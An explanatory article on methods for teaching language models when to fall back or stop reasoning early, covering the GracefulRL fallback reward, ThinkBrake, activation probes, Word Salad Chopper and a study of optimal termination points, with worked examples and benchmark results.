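If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model that can't solve a task gets no more reward for admitting it than for making an error. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced GracefulRL, which adds a third outcome, called a fallback, that earns c, a value between 0 and 1. Depending on the task, the fallback might be saying "I don't know", undoing changes or handing the work to another system. A model that maximises expected reward should fall back when its chance of success is below c.

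Training directly on this reward often failed. In a maze with a hard goal and an easily reached safe square, a standard algorithm soon learned to always go to the safe square when c was 0.3 or more, but it almost never went there when c was 0.1. Once a model nearly always falls back, it rarely samples a success to learn from, and the updates that could change its behaviour become tiny.

GracefulRL instead maximises

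(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, which keeps up the pressure to solve the task. Suppose a simple model with three possible outcomes falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time. With c = 0.5, the ordinary objective raises the model's raw score for success in proportion to 0.005. GracefulRL raises it in proportion to about 0.495, roughly 100 times as much.

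The new objective also changes the best behaviour on hard problems. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and the model can only choose how often to try. It should always try if q is at least c. Otherwise, the formula is highest when the model tries a share

(1 − c) / (1 − q)

of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, it should still try 22% of the time, whereas the ordinary objective would favour never trying. These attempts preserve a chance to improve but also produce errors. If none of the sampled attempts succeeds, the first term contributes nothing to the update and the model learns only to avoid errors.

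Arora and colleagues trained one model with five values of c, each paired with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered every problem at the least cautious setting, it got about 21% of them right. At the most cautious setting, it would then have answered about 27% of the problems and got two-thirds of those right.

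They also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where opening a mine is an error and surviving without clearing the board is a fallback. With c = 0.5, the success rate was 77.4% and the error rate 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained only to win. A standard algorithm with the same c never cleared the board or hit a mine. To fall back in this game, the model avoids risky moves until the turns run out, so it learned when to stop taking risks but not when to end the run.

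GracefulRL teaches a model to recognise that success is unlikely, but not that it has already succeeded. A solved problem earns a reward of 1 whether or not more text follows, so the method does nothing directly about over-generation. How much premature termination it causes depends on c. At c = 0.8, the objective favours giving up about a third of the time on a problem that the model would solve in 70% of attempts. The researchers didn't test coding agents or long tasks, where choosing a safe fallback may be harder.

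### Stopping during decoding

A program can also end a model's reasoning early without retraining the model. ThinkBrake, a method from 2025, compares the probability of the token that ends the reasoning with that of the most likely alternative. It makes this comparison only at the end of a reasoning step, and stops if

log p(alternative) − log p(end)

is at or below a threshold.

Greedy decoding continues whenever another token is even slightly more likely than the end token. Ending the reasoning when their log-probabilities differ by less than a set threshold could help with these near-ties. If "Wait" has a probability of 41% and the end token 40%, the difference is about 0.025, so a threshold of 0.1 would end the reasoning. If the alternative has a probability of 95% and the end token 0.01%, the difference is about 9.2 and the model continues. The test adds little computation because the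 model has already calculated the probabilities. But it measures the model's tendency to stop, not whether the answer is right, and a high threshold would end the reasoning too early when that tendency is slight.

Other confidence tests use a trial answer. The program interrupts the reasoning, has the model answer and calculates the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens. If the probability is high enough, the program keeps the answer. Otherwise, it removes the interruption and lets the reasoning continue. This comes closer to recognising completion, but a model that is confidently wrong will stop too early, and the trial answers use extra tokens.

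A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. If h is the list of activations at the end of a reasoning step, a linear probe estimates the chance that stopping there would give a right answer as

σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights w and the constant b to past responses whose answers they can check. The probe then needs no answer key when the model is in use, though its estimates may be poor on tasks unlike those it was fitted to.

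Liu, Qu and colleagues used a probe on model activations to distinguish conversations that contained enough information from their altered versions. The probe classified 58.1% of test conversations correctly with the original model's activations and 77.4% with those of the model trained with CaRT. The test had only about 31 conversations, so these figures represent roughly 18 and 24 correct answers. When the trained model decided for itself, on the full set of 102 conversations, it was right 66.3% of the time. Its activations may therefore contain information about completion that it doesn't fully use in its decisions.

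*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie et al., 2025) detects useless repetition with a linear classifier that reads the model's activations at the blank line after each chunk of reasoning. When the classifier finds repetition, the method cuts it off, adds a short prompt and has the model generate again.

This method detects when the model is not making progress, not when it has completed the task. It can save most of the tokens in a loop that would otherwise run to the limit. But the model may still lack the ideas it needs, as the student model usually did in the sorting problem that Pipis and colleagues studied. The classifier could also end useful work if the model returns to an earlier step before trying something new.

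### Distance from the best stopping point

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026), Guan, Li and colleagues measured how much models could gain from stopping at better times. Six models answered 963 maths, science and coding questions, with 16 attempts at each. The researchers cut off every attempt at many points and sampled 16 answers from each point.

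The researchers then used the answer key to find the best choices that three kinds of method could make. A router decides before the reasoning starts whether the model should reason fully or not at all. A budget method sets a token cap for each question. An early-exit method can stop each attempt at a different point. Full reasoning averaged 72.33% accuracy.

| With perfect choices | Router | Budget for each question | Early exit |
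|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget needed to match full reasoning | 71.4% | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Highest accuracy | about 73% | about 76% | about 81% |
| Token budget needed to reach it | 94.2% | 87.2% | 58.6% |

The budgets are shares of the tokens used in full reasoning. Early exit must do at least as well as the others here, because it can copy any choice they make, so the size of its advantage is more informative than the ranking. Two attempts at the same question can reach their best point at very different times, so even a perfectly chosen cap will suit some attempts badly. A router or a budget method also can't recognise completion, since it chooses before the model has done any work.

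Guan and colleagues adapted three published methods to their test, one of each kind, with ThinkBrake as the early-exit method. All three fell well short of the best choices available to them, though the paper plots these gaps without giving an average. The token counts also exclude the computation needed to produce the stopping signals, so they overstate the savings.

Some of the distance from the optimum is sampling noise that no method could exploit. Suppose a model's true chance of being right is 50% at each of 30 possible stopping points. With 16 sampled answers at each point, the best of the 30 would typically appear about 75% accurate. In the study, accuracy fell by an average of 11.07 percentage points from the best measured point to the end of the reasoning when four answers were sampled per point, and by 9.03 points with 16. More samples would probably reduce the measured fall further.

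Stopping too early could also lose far more than perfect timing would gain. When the six models answered without reasoning, their average accuracy was 36.25%, about half their average with full reasoning. On AIME problems it was 13.07%.
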